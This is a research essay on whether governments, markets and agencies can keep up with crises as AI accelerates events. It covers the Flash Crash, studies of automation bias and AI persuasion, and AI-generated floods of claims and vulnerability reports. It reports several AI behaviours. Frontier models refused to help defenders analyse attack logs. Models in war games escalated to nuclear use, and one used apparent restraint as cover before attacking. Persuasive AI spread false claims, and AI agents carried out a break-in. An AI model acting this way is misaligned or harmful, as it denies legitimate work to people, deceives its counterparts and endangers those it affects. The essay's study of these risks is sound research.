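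Quarantelli says planners almost always assume a disaster rather than a catastrophe. They expect local officials to lead, which is realistic when the officials have offices and telephones. In a catastrophe, outsiders often have to take over, and friction between them and local people becomes a serious problem. Agencies also assess the situation more slowly than in a disaster, and the information they exchange is less accurate. In New Orleans, hospitals, hotels and households made many decisions on their own, and Quarantelli thought it unrealistic to expect any central authority to control them all.

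Quarantelli found that individuals behave much the same in disasters as in larger catastrophes. They seldom panic, families usually evacuate together, and neighbours help one another. Organisations differ more between the two, and whole societies differ most. Findings about how ordinary people treat each other in an emergency may therefore apply to an intelligence explosion better than findings about agencies do, at least if people face the same kind of physical danger.

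If an event counts as a catastrophe under Quarantelli's distinction because it disabled the responders, then responders do worse in catastrophes by definition. The label only helps planners if they can apply it in advance, which they sometimes can. A map can show, for example, that a hospital and the neighbouring towns lie on the same flood plain. For AI, planners could check whether hospitals, police and the agencies that normally help them all rely on the same software, which one cyberattack might disable. Quarantelli's evidence is also preliminary, because he wrote the essay soon after the storm, before any systematic studies, and he described the police figures as anecdotal.

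### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, in what traders came to call the Flash Crash, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. By then computers were trading far faster than people could follow. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash.

The first sharp fall came in the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The regulators' final report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traced much of the selling pressure to one firm that was trying to protect itself against a fall in the market. According to a passage of the report quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the firm's computer program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, out of an intended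 75,000. Longer-term investors as a group sold 30,000 more contracts than they bought. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers came forward, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains how the safeguard works. Many investors leave standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The exchange's system checks whether the next sales would set off a chain that took the price outside a fixed range, which for the E-mini was 6 points either way. If so, it stops trading before the chain begins. Nobody at the exchange had to notice the danger or decide anything that afternoon, because people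 had written the rule earlier, when they had time to think.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said that the pause let traders enter, change and cancel orders, and that this ultimately led to the rally. CME Group had an obvious interest in saying so, though prices did turn just after the pause. But a pause that starts only when prices have fallen very fast will often come near the bottom, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. We can't tell how much from one afternoon with no comparison. The safeguard had also stopped E-mini trading several times during the 2008 financial crisis, and comparing those occasions with falls that only just missed the trigger would give better evidence.

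The pause also did not restore normal trading in the rest of the market. The trade publication FOW reports in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* that the firm's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time prices were rising. About 14 per cent of shares and funds fell much further than the market as a whole, some to a single cent. In the ten minutes after 2:45, some sales went through at absurd prices that dealers had posted only as placeholders.

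The New York Stock Exchange's slowdown that day was more controversial. When a share price moved too fast, the exchange slowed its own trading in that share to let more buyers arrive, but other exchanges kept trading it at full speed. Some critics told the regulators that this made matters worse because orders went to the other exchanges. Others thought the slowdown had brought in buyers and softened the fall. In the E-mini market, everyone had to stop at once, so nobody lost by waiting. Writing about 1914, Holsti similarly argued that being able to delay is not enough unless leaders prefer to wait and believe their rivals will wait too. An agency that slowed its own decisions in an intelligence explosion could have the same problem as the New York exchange if others did not slow down too.

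In an early version of their study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell many times a day, did not start the crash but made prices swing more. The later version reports that these firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The two conclusions are compatible because a pattern that is harmless on an ordinary day can do damage under unusual selling pressure. The fixed-responder assumption held for these traders' habits, but it would have been a mistake to infer from three calm days that the market could absorb a big sale.

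Regulators responded much more slowly. Within about two weeks, according to the SEC, officials and exchanges were designing pauses for individual shares. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May, the final ones to 30 September and an advisory committee's recommendations to 18 February 2011. The explanation took almost five months and the advice more than nine, for a fall that lasted minutes, partly because exchanges recorded trades in different formats and nobody had fully automated the collection of data. The committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but, as FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports, warned that it might be too short if important news broke. In five seconds, computers can send new orders before traders have had time to read and discuss an announcement.

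### What the cases have in common

One way to apply Steel's method of comparing a process stage by stage is to look at how responders' capacity changed, how long they took to adapt and how much the technology decided for them.

| Case | Change in capacity | Lag before responders adapted | Role of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | Up for ministries in control and information, down in time to reflect. More work for embassies. | Diplomats soon coped with the new routine, but cost still limited use in 1914. | Carried messages. People decided. |
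| Hurricane Katrina | Sharply down for local agencies. Households and outsiders made up for some of it. | Longer than the emergency. Local officials often can't resume their usual work until well into the recovery. | None. The driver was a storm. |
| Flash Crash | Up in trading speed and automatic protection, down in people's ability to follow events. | About two weeks to start on new safeguards, over nine months for the committee's advice. | Decided when to trade and when to stop, within rules that people had set. |

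The telegraph and the Flash Crash both increased some responders' capacity and hindered others, so a single figure for the change in capacity would be misleading. Delays in learning from a crisis matter even more for an intelligence explosion. A regulator that needs nine months to learn from a crisis can still be ready for the next one if it comes ten years later. If technology moved ten times faster and that gap shrank to one year, the regulator would have only three months to put what it learned into practice. If two such crises came in the same year, it could face the second with the rules that failed in the first. The five-second trading pause in the Flash Crash avoided this problem because it was already in place, but its designers had to know roughly what kind of emergency to expect.

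We can't estimate from these cases how often responders adapt in time. They are famous because something went badly wrong or nearly did, and historians would have written much less about diplomats who handled a flood of telegrams well. Even three crises picked at random would be too few. If responders adapted too slowly in only 37 per cent of all crises, a sample of three would still consist entirely of such failures about one time in twenty. Holsti saw the same limit in his own work, remarking that if the pattern of 1914 appeared in only one crisis in ten, a social scientist might reject his hypotheses, but with modern weapons even one failure of deterrence would be too many.

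None of these drivers offered its own judgement. A telegraph cable carried Moltke's advice to Vienna but could not assess it. The selling program on 6 May timed each sale, but people had decided that the firm should sell 75,000 contracts, and the program could not warn them against selling that afternoon. An AI adviser could give such a warning, but it could also persuade a sensible official to make a mistake. Leaders have always had human advisers who could do both, but those advisers were not the cause of the crisis, and no adviser in 1914 could have worked for Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg at the same time. One AI model could advise all the governments in a dispute, and if it misjudged the danger, they might all make the same mistake.

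## Experiments on people advised or persuaded by AI

Experiments can measure whether people decide better with an AI adviser, and what they do when its advice is wrong.

### Forecasting and analysis

Responders in a crisis have to predict what will happen next, and AI seems to help with this. Schoenegger and Park (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people six questions about future events and let them consult an AI assistant. One version of the assistant gave advice in the style of the best human forecasters, and another was designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group used a weaker model that offered no specific forecasts. People with either of the stronger assistants were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group.

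Oddly, the overconfident assistant helped almost as much as the good one. Excluding one question that had an outsized effect on the results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the overconfident one by 29 per cent. People may have discounted the overconfidence, or they may have gained mainly from facts and arguments that both assistants supplied. Either way, this is evidence of better judgement, at least when people have only six questions to think about. The study did not test whether they could answer more questions in the same time, which would matter more when people are overloaded.

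AI can also suggest options. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a report on a war game about Taiwan, an AI played a national security council. It sometimes recommended responses that the human decision-makers would have adopted if they had thought of them. It also ignored some questions, so someone had to check that its answers were complete. How much extra options help depends on what the group lacks. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers needed time to argue about a blockade more than they needed someone to suggest it.

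### Following wrong advice

People sometimes follow a usually reliable machine when it is wrong, which psychologists call *automation bias*. The opposite error, ignoring a machine that deserves trust, is called *algorithm aversion*. Both errors have killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in which Patriot missile crews relied on faulty automatic identification. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this.

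Horowitz and Kahn tested a simplified version of the same task on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Some of these changes were improvements, so only part of this deference to AI was misplaced trust.

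People also changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they had less time or the aircraft were better hidden. If busy officials behave the same way, they will rely on AI most when they have the least time to check it.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where anyone could work out the right answer from the picture, cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9 per cent of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8 and 18 per cent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was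 still being tested.

This suggests that training can protect responders from misplaced trust, but the two groups differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. Cadets also knew more about AI and were much better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds. The adjusted estimates account for knowledge and practice scores but can't account for the three years between the surveys.

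Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that training did not reduce algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so there were about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the published total of 516. If the total does include rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after hearing the AI agree would count as having rejected correct advice.

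More accurate AI may not solve the problem of misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its users catch half of the mistakes, leaving errors in 5 per cent of cases. If a better model is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases and its users stop checking, all of its mistakes get through. The users make fewer mistakes overall, but they have lost the habit of checking, which they would need if an unfamiliar crisis made the model much less accurate.

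### Language models in crisis games

In most of the research on AI in international crises, the AI makes the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), eight AI agents, each running a country, played through simulated crises. They chose from 27 actions over 14 days, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Agents running on all five models tested escalated at the start, and no model de-escalated significantly afterwards. Escalation was on average higher at the end than at the beginning, but most of the increases were too small to rule out chance. The study had no human players, so we can't tell whether people would have escalated less.

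*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared how 214 national security experts and several language models handled the same US–China crisis over Taiwan in separate games. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The game had only two moves, and choices in the first did not affect the situation in the second, so players never faced the consequences of their own escalation.

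Payne's own study is longer and uses later models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against each other or against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides secretly chose one of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most conciliatory choice they made was to return to the starting position, which they did in about 7 per cent of actions.

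In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games against the others. The models in Payne's games could reason as much before each move as they could without a deadline, but they knew when a losing position would become final. The results therefore don't directly support Robert Kennedy's remark about a faster missile crisis, which was about advisers with less time to think. Payne also notes that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain some of the change.

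The other models did not predict this. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. Gemini had considered that the restraint might be a cover, but still forecast that it would continue. An AI adviser can evidently make the same mistake as a historian who applies findings from quiet years to a crisis.

According to a reply in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, games between models offer little insight into a nuclear conflict that people control. This is a fair objection to using the games to study AI advice, because a president could reject a recommendation to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. If they escalate because of how a game is written, the results may be a poor guide to how the same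 model would behave when working for a foreign ministry.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, give some reason to think the setting affects how models behave. They compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with groups of American students in four training exercises about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, and used little of the threatening language found in Payne's games.

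In the first round, each model chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. The models' second-round choices therefore predicted the students' choices hardly better than chance. The exercises had no correct answers and the students were not experts, so low agreement doesn't mean the models chose worse.

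AI advice can also change for trivial reasons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites an earlier finding that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the decisions models made. Two officials in the same ministry could therefore ask about the same crisis and receive different recommendations. They might then spend time working out which to believe, or each might act on the answer they received without knowing about the other.

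None of these games compared how well officials decide with and without an AI adviser. They suggest that an adviser could push its users towards escalation, and that the danger varies with the model and the situation, but they can't show how often users would follow its advice.

### Persuasion

An official also has to deal with AI that works for somebody else. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled human persuaders. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

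The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved participants' views by 8.3 points, and the AI moved views 4.6 points further. Some of the debaters later had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The coaching narrowed the gap, but none of the people tested did as well as the average AI.

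The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across people and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

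An agency could therefore protect itself somewhat by limiting the length and frequency of the messages it accepts. The experiment changed both at once, so we don't know which limit matters more. Short messages would also leave out useful information, so the agency would be harder to manipulate but would learn less.

The effects extended to donations of real money, though only small amounts. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

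In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants. The AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to almost nothing. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This decline is more reassuring about elections, where a campaign would have to keep talking to the same voters, than about a crisis, where someone who wants a minister to approve an air strike only needs the minister to be convinced for a day.

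Ministers may be harder to persuade than paid survey participants. They know more about the subject, which slightly reduced the AI's advantage in the experiments, and they have colleagues to argue with. They may also have their own AI to check claims. But someone who has to check 37 claims in one conversation will have less time for other problems, even if none of the claims persuades them. Persuasive AI can therefore reduce responders' capacity as well as lead them to wrong decisions.

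### When many governments ask the same model

If five governments rely on separate advisers, they will probably make different mistakes. If each misjudges one crisis in ten, independently of the others, all five will be wrong together in one crisis in 100,000. If all five follow the same AI, and it is wrong one time in ten, all five will be wrong in one crisis in ten. The average number of mistaken governments is the same in both cases, but when the shared AI is wrong, no government will have judged the crisis correctly, so none can warn or help the others.

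We can express the loss of independence as a number. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average forecast is only as good as that of a smaller number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between AI agents that run on the same model and answer the same questions. It was about 0.68, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, where perfect correlation would have made them worth one. In a simulated market, ten such agents were right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent working alone. That difference is within the margin of error, but adding nine agents clearly did not help much. A ministry that asked ten copies of the same AI for a second opinion would therefore learn little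 more than if it had asked one.

Using different companies' models may not help much either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For people, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3, according to another study Spiro cites. By the formula above, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3). Spiro suggests that their errors are similar because the companies train the models on much of the same text, tune them in similar ways and use similar designs.

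But Spiro's method exaggerates the similarity. He measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who knew nothing and answered "50 per cent" to every question would be wrong by the same amount in the same direction each time, so their errors would be perfectly correlated even though neither had influenced the other. Some of the 0.77 must come from the shared outcomes, but the study doesn't show how much. The models are also several generations old.

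The crisis games point to more variety between models. In Payne's games, Claude escalated steadily, Gemini was erratic and GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour when it faced a deadline. Agreement among Solopova and colleagues' six models was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Including the students lowered it to 0.39, so the models were only slightly more like each other than like people. We therefore have good evidence that copies of one model make the same mistakes, and weaker evidence that rival models do.

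Correlated advice only leads to correlated decisions if people follow it. Spiro looked for signs that they do in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. People's forecasts did move towards what the AI models would have said, but no more than we would expect if both were moving towards the truth. The test would probably have missed a small effect, and the comparison ended soon after ChatGPT appeared. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them, though an overworked official with a better model would have more.

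### The missing experiment

In all these studies, people worked on one task at a time. They identified an aircraft, answered a forecasting question or discussed a single policy, usually within a few minutes and with little at stake. No published experiment appears to have given people AI advice while they handled several crises at once. Without one, we can't tell how AI would change the effect of overload.

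Suppose we put teams of officials through a simulated day with either one crisis or four, and give half the teams an AI adviser. The table shows three possible results, with invented rates of serious error.

| Teams | One crisis | Four crises | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| With AI, if extra crises do as much harm as before | 8% | 28% | 20 points |
| With AI, if it takes over much of the extra work | 8% | 14% | 6 points |
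| With AI, if busy teams stop checking its advice | 8% | 38% | 30 points |

An experiment with only one crisis would show the same fall in errors, from 10 to 8 per cent, in all three cases. Comparing the increases in the last column tests the fixed-responder assumption. If the increase is still 20 points with AI, historical findings about the effect of load would apply to these teams, even though the teams make slightly fewer mistakes. If it is 6 points, those findings would overstate the effect, and if it is 30 points, they would understate it.

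Earlier studies have tried many parts of such an experiment. *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in 2023, in which players with at least ten years' experience in national security faced a rival whose use of AI was uncertain. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés played an Arctic crisis against an AI that acted as Russia. An AI opponent like this could run four crises at once and respond to each team's moves, which would otherwise take a large staff.

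The experimenters should secretly make some of the advice wrong, as Horowitz and Kahn did, to see whether teams with four crises catch fewer mistakes than teams with one. Advice should also take some effort to obtain, because people under heavy load might stop asking for it, and the experimenters would miss this if it appeared automatically. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a game in which participants act as city managers and, in one part, must enter a code within a time limit to consult an AI. Some teams could share one model while others use different ones, to test whether shared advice leads people to make the same mistakes.

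AI would also cause some of the crises in an intelligence explosion, so in a further set of games the opponents could use AI to forge evidence and flood the teams with persuasive messages. Comparing these games with the others would show whether the adviser still helps when the opponents have AI too. Independent experts who do not know which teams had AI should judge the decisions. The experimenters should record how long it took before anyone dealt with each crisis and how much of that time people spent in discussion, which would give a first measurement of the human share of the delay.

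Such an experiment would be expensive but possible. Suppose error rates typically vary by 15 points between teams in the same condition. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between an increase of 20 points and one of 6, we would need about 36 teams in each of the four conditions, or 144 teams. With three people per team, that is 432 officials, twice the number of experts in *Human vs. Machine*. If each team played both a quiet day and a busy one, and its results on the two days were moderately correlated (0.5), we would need only 36 teams in total, or 108 officials.

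A newer model would probably have replaced the adviser by the time the results were published. The experimenters could keep the scenarios secret and repeat the games with new officials and each new generation of AI. If the increase in errors under load kept shrinking from one model to the next, forecasters would have some reason to expect responders to become more capable. If it stayed at about 20 points while the AI improved at everything else, the people would probably be the limiting factor. A simulated day still could not reproduce months of exhaustion or the fear of starting a real war.

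## Agencies, security teams and newsrooms where AI is already at work

Courts, benefit offices, security teams and software companies now receive work that AI has created or multiplied, and many of them also use AI to deal with it. Some have already worked this way for months. None of them faces anything like an intelligence explosion, and nobody designed these changes as experiments. But their workload and their capacity to handle it are changing at the same time, which did not happen in the best studies of past overload.

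### Claims, complaints and 4,000-page letters

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in which AI seems to have caused a surge of work for a government service. They included cases where requests became more numerous, or longer and more complicated, if this put a substantial strain on the service. They call this "agentic flooding", but in most cases people used ordinary chatbots to write the text and submitted it themselves.

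The effort of dealing with a government normally keeps demand down. If a claim for £1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of success, it is worth £50 on average. A claimant won't bother if writing it takes an afternoon she values at £100, but she will if a chatbot cuts the work to £5 worth of her time. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attribute most of a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. People there now challenge refusals more often when a lot of money is at stake, though there is no evidence that they are more likely to win.

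To find their cases, Schmitz and colleagues used language models to search 12 countries for 13 kinds of service. This produced 2,288 candidates. They kept a case only if it met three conditions:

- AI could plausibly have made the service easier to use, for example by drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
- Official statements or another good source described a change in demand that fitted this explanation. A rise in the figures was not enough.
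- Officials, or a reputable outside source such as an established newspaper, blamed AI for the change.

The 84 cases that passed came from 11 of the countries, and in 58 of them officials themselves blamed AI. Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the surges. Demand for public services also depends on the economy, changes in the law and much else. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and for some services demand began rising before the release of ChatGPT. The search covered only surges, so the dataset can't show how common they are.

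Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI were not to blame, agencies in many countries would have had to make the same mistake independently. That is reasonable, but officials read the same news about AI, and an agency with a long backlog might rather blame chatbots than its own management. On the other hand, the dataset probably misses some real cases, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a short online form.

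Governments responded to the surge in just over half of the cases. In 21 cases (25 per cent) they introduced AI tools, for example to analyse public comments on British planning proposals or to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. Nearly all these tools handle a single step of the work. If sorting comments takes a tenth of an office's time, sorting them instantly would raise the office's capacity by only 11 per cent.

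In 14 cases (17 per cent) governments made the service harder to use, which Schmitz and colleagues call adding friction. The Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. A £60 fee would deter the claimant with the £50 claim, but also someone with an excellent claim who doesn't have £60. Schmitz and colleagues warn that friction mostly keeps out poor and vulnerable people.

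They still expect friction to be enough to stop most floods. They base this on earlier surges, such as mass campaigns of comments on proposed regulations, and did not measure whether the responses in their own cases worked. They are therefore also relying on evidence from past responders and applicants, and AI could make that evidence less applicable. Software can already solve many of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and a fee would not stop someone willing to pay it from sending a 4,000-page letter.

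Friction can also hide overload. A new fee shortens an agency's queue whether it deters bad claims or good ones, so a researcher who looked only at waiting times would conclude that the agency had coped. In an intelligence explosion, governments could use fees to reduce only part of the load, such as lawsuits, and would need other ways to deal with problems like the spread of a computer virus.

Budgets also depend on friction, because the British Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on the share of eligible people who claimed in the past. Suppose 100,000 people are eligible for a benefit and 60,000 claim it. If chatbots persuade half of the others to apply, claims rise by a third, although nobody's circumstances have changed. Schmitz and colleagues recommend checking now which services depend on friction. The better remedies, such as digital identity systems and redesigned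 forms, can take years, so an agency that waits for the surge may have little choice but to make applying harder.

### A database that stopped analysing everything

Each publicly known software flaw gets a record called a CVE. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database add details, such as the flaw's severity and the products affected, which security teams use to decide what to fix first. Making flaws harder to report would be self-defeating, so the American agency that keeps these records had to find another way to cope with the number of reports.

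Submissions to the database rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to a notice by NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs it. NIST's analysts completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. The two percentages cover different periods, so we can't compare them directly. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 48,171 new records in 2025, about 6,000 more than the analysts completed.

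NIST does not mention AI as a cause of the surge, and much of the rise must have other causes. For example, the developers of the Linux operating system began issuing their own CVEs in February 2024 and assign them to many minor faults. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that Harold Booth of NIST, speaking at a conference in April 2026, attributed one part of the growth largely to new tools based on language models. That part was an increase in product identifiers, the standard names for affected software.

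The evidence for AI's influence is stronger later in 2026. @IT's *Claude Mythos発表後、CVEが異常増加 7月は発表前の5倍に* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, reports data from the research group Epoch AI showing that 21 large organisations published about 2,500 serious flaws in July. That is five times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. Epoch AI does not claim that the model caused the increase. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws.

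SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) cites a projection of about 96,000 new vulnerability records for 2026. If NIST's analysts increased their output by another 45 per cent, they would complete about 61,000, and the annual shortfall would grow from 6,000 to 35,000. An agency can therefore become much more productive and still fall further behind each year.

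On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every software flaw it lists. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be using and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or classes as critical. It still lists the rest but has not scheduled them for analysis. NIST also set aside its backlog of records published before March, and it no longer routinely gives its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. The backlog had been growing since early 2024, so the agency took about two years to make this one large change, much as Jones and Baumgartner would expect.

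These rules take little effort to apply, because analysts can often tell which software a flaw affects without studying it closely. But a company whose software is not on the government's lists may have to assess a new flaw itself. NIST accepts that its rules will miss some serious flaws, and people can email it to ask for an analysis.

AI also adds reports of flaws that don't exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, which had still reached the official database. JFrog sells security products, and one repository can't show how common the problem is. But invented flaws take up analysts' time, and they are more likely to go unnoticed when NIST examines fewer records.

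NIST has stopped promising to clear its backlog, but it hopes that automation will eventually let it keep up. Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that the agency asked the public in August how to modernise the database for AI. The load has therefore risen before most of the help has arrived, as in the queue example where AI reached the office six months late.

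### A response that took hours

A security team in the middle of an attack can't put off its analysis in this way. In July 2026 AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts security alerts helped detect the intrusion. The staff then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened, list the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

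That is the company's own estimate, and people had no similar attack to analyse by hand for comparison. It also covers only the analysis. The intruders had moved through several internal systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alarms so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day. This suggests that some of the delay came from getting a person's attention.

The staff had first tried to analyze the log with leading models from AI companies' online services. The models refused because the log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. This also kept the stolen passwords from leaving the company.

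Capacity therefore depended on which AI the staff were allowed to use, as well as on how good AI had become. A forecaster who assumed that defenders would have the best available models would have been too optimistic. Hugging Face had the computers and expertise to run a substitute at short notice, but many hospitals and town councils would not be able to do the same.

The same safeguards that reduce load by hindering attackers can also reduce capacity by hindering defenders. Suppose a team faces ten attacks a month and each takes a day to analyse. If safeguards prevent half of the attacks but force the team to use a method that takes three days, its work increases from 10 days to 15. If they prevent eight of the ten, the work falls to 6 days, even with the slower method. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards, and advises other companies to choose and test a model of their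 own before an emergency. AI companies could also approve security teams in advance. Like the five-second trading pause, either arrangement has to be set up before it is needed.

### What happened to the reviewers

The best measurements of people checking AI's work come from software companies. A programmer who wants to change a product submits a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reads the change before it goes in. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools.

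*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. AI probably doesn't explain all of that rise. The paper's main estimate, from comparing developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same months, was about a 1.5-fold increase.

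The company also had more active developers by the end, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company handled the extra load mainly with AI reviewers, which looked at about 19 per cent of pull requests before and 84 per cent by the end. The table combines the study's percentages with the growth in volume, for every 100 pull requests before the target.

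| What people did with a pull request | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests, but the number of reviewers also grew by half. If ten people commented on the original 39, each handled 3.9, while fifteen people commenting on 65 would handle 4.3 each. So each reviewer's capacity for this kind of work hardly grew, even at a company with all the AI it wanted. He and colleagues found the same for the median reviewer, who commented on about three pull requests a month throughout but approved twice as many without comment.

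Someone who assumed that responders would stay the same would have been nearly right about how many changes a person could comment on, but would not have predicted that the company would let a third of its changes through without human review.

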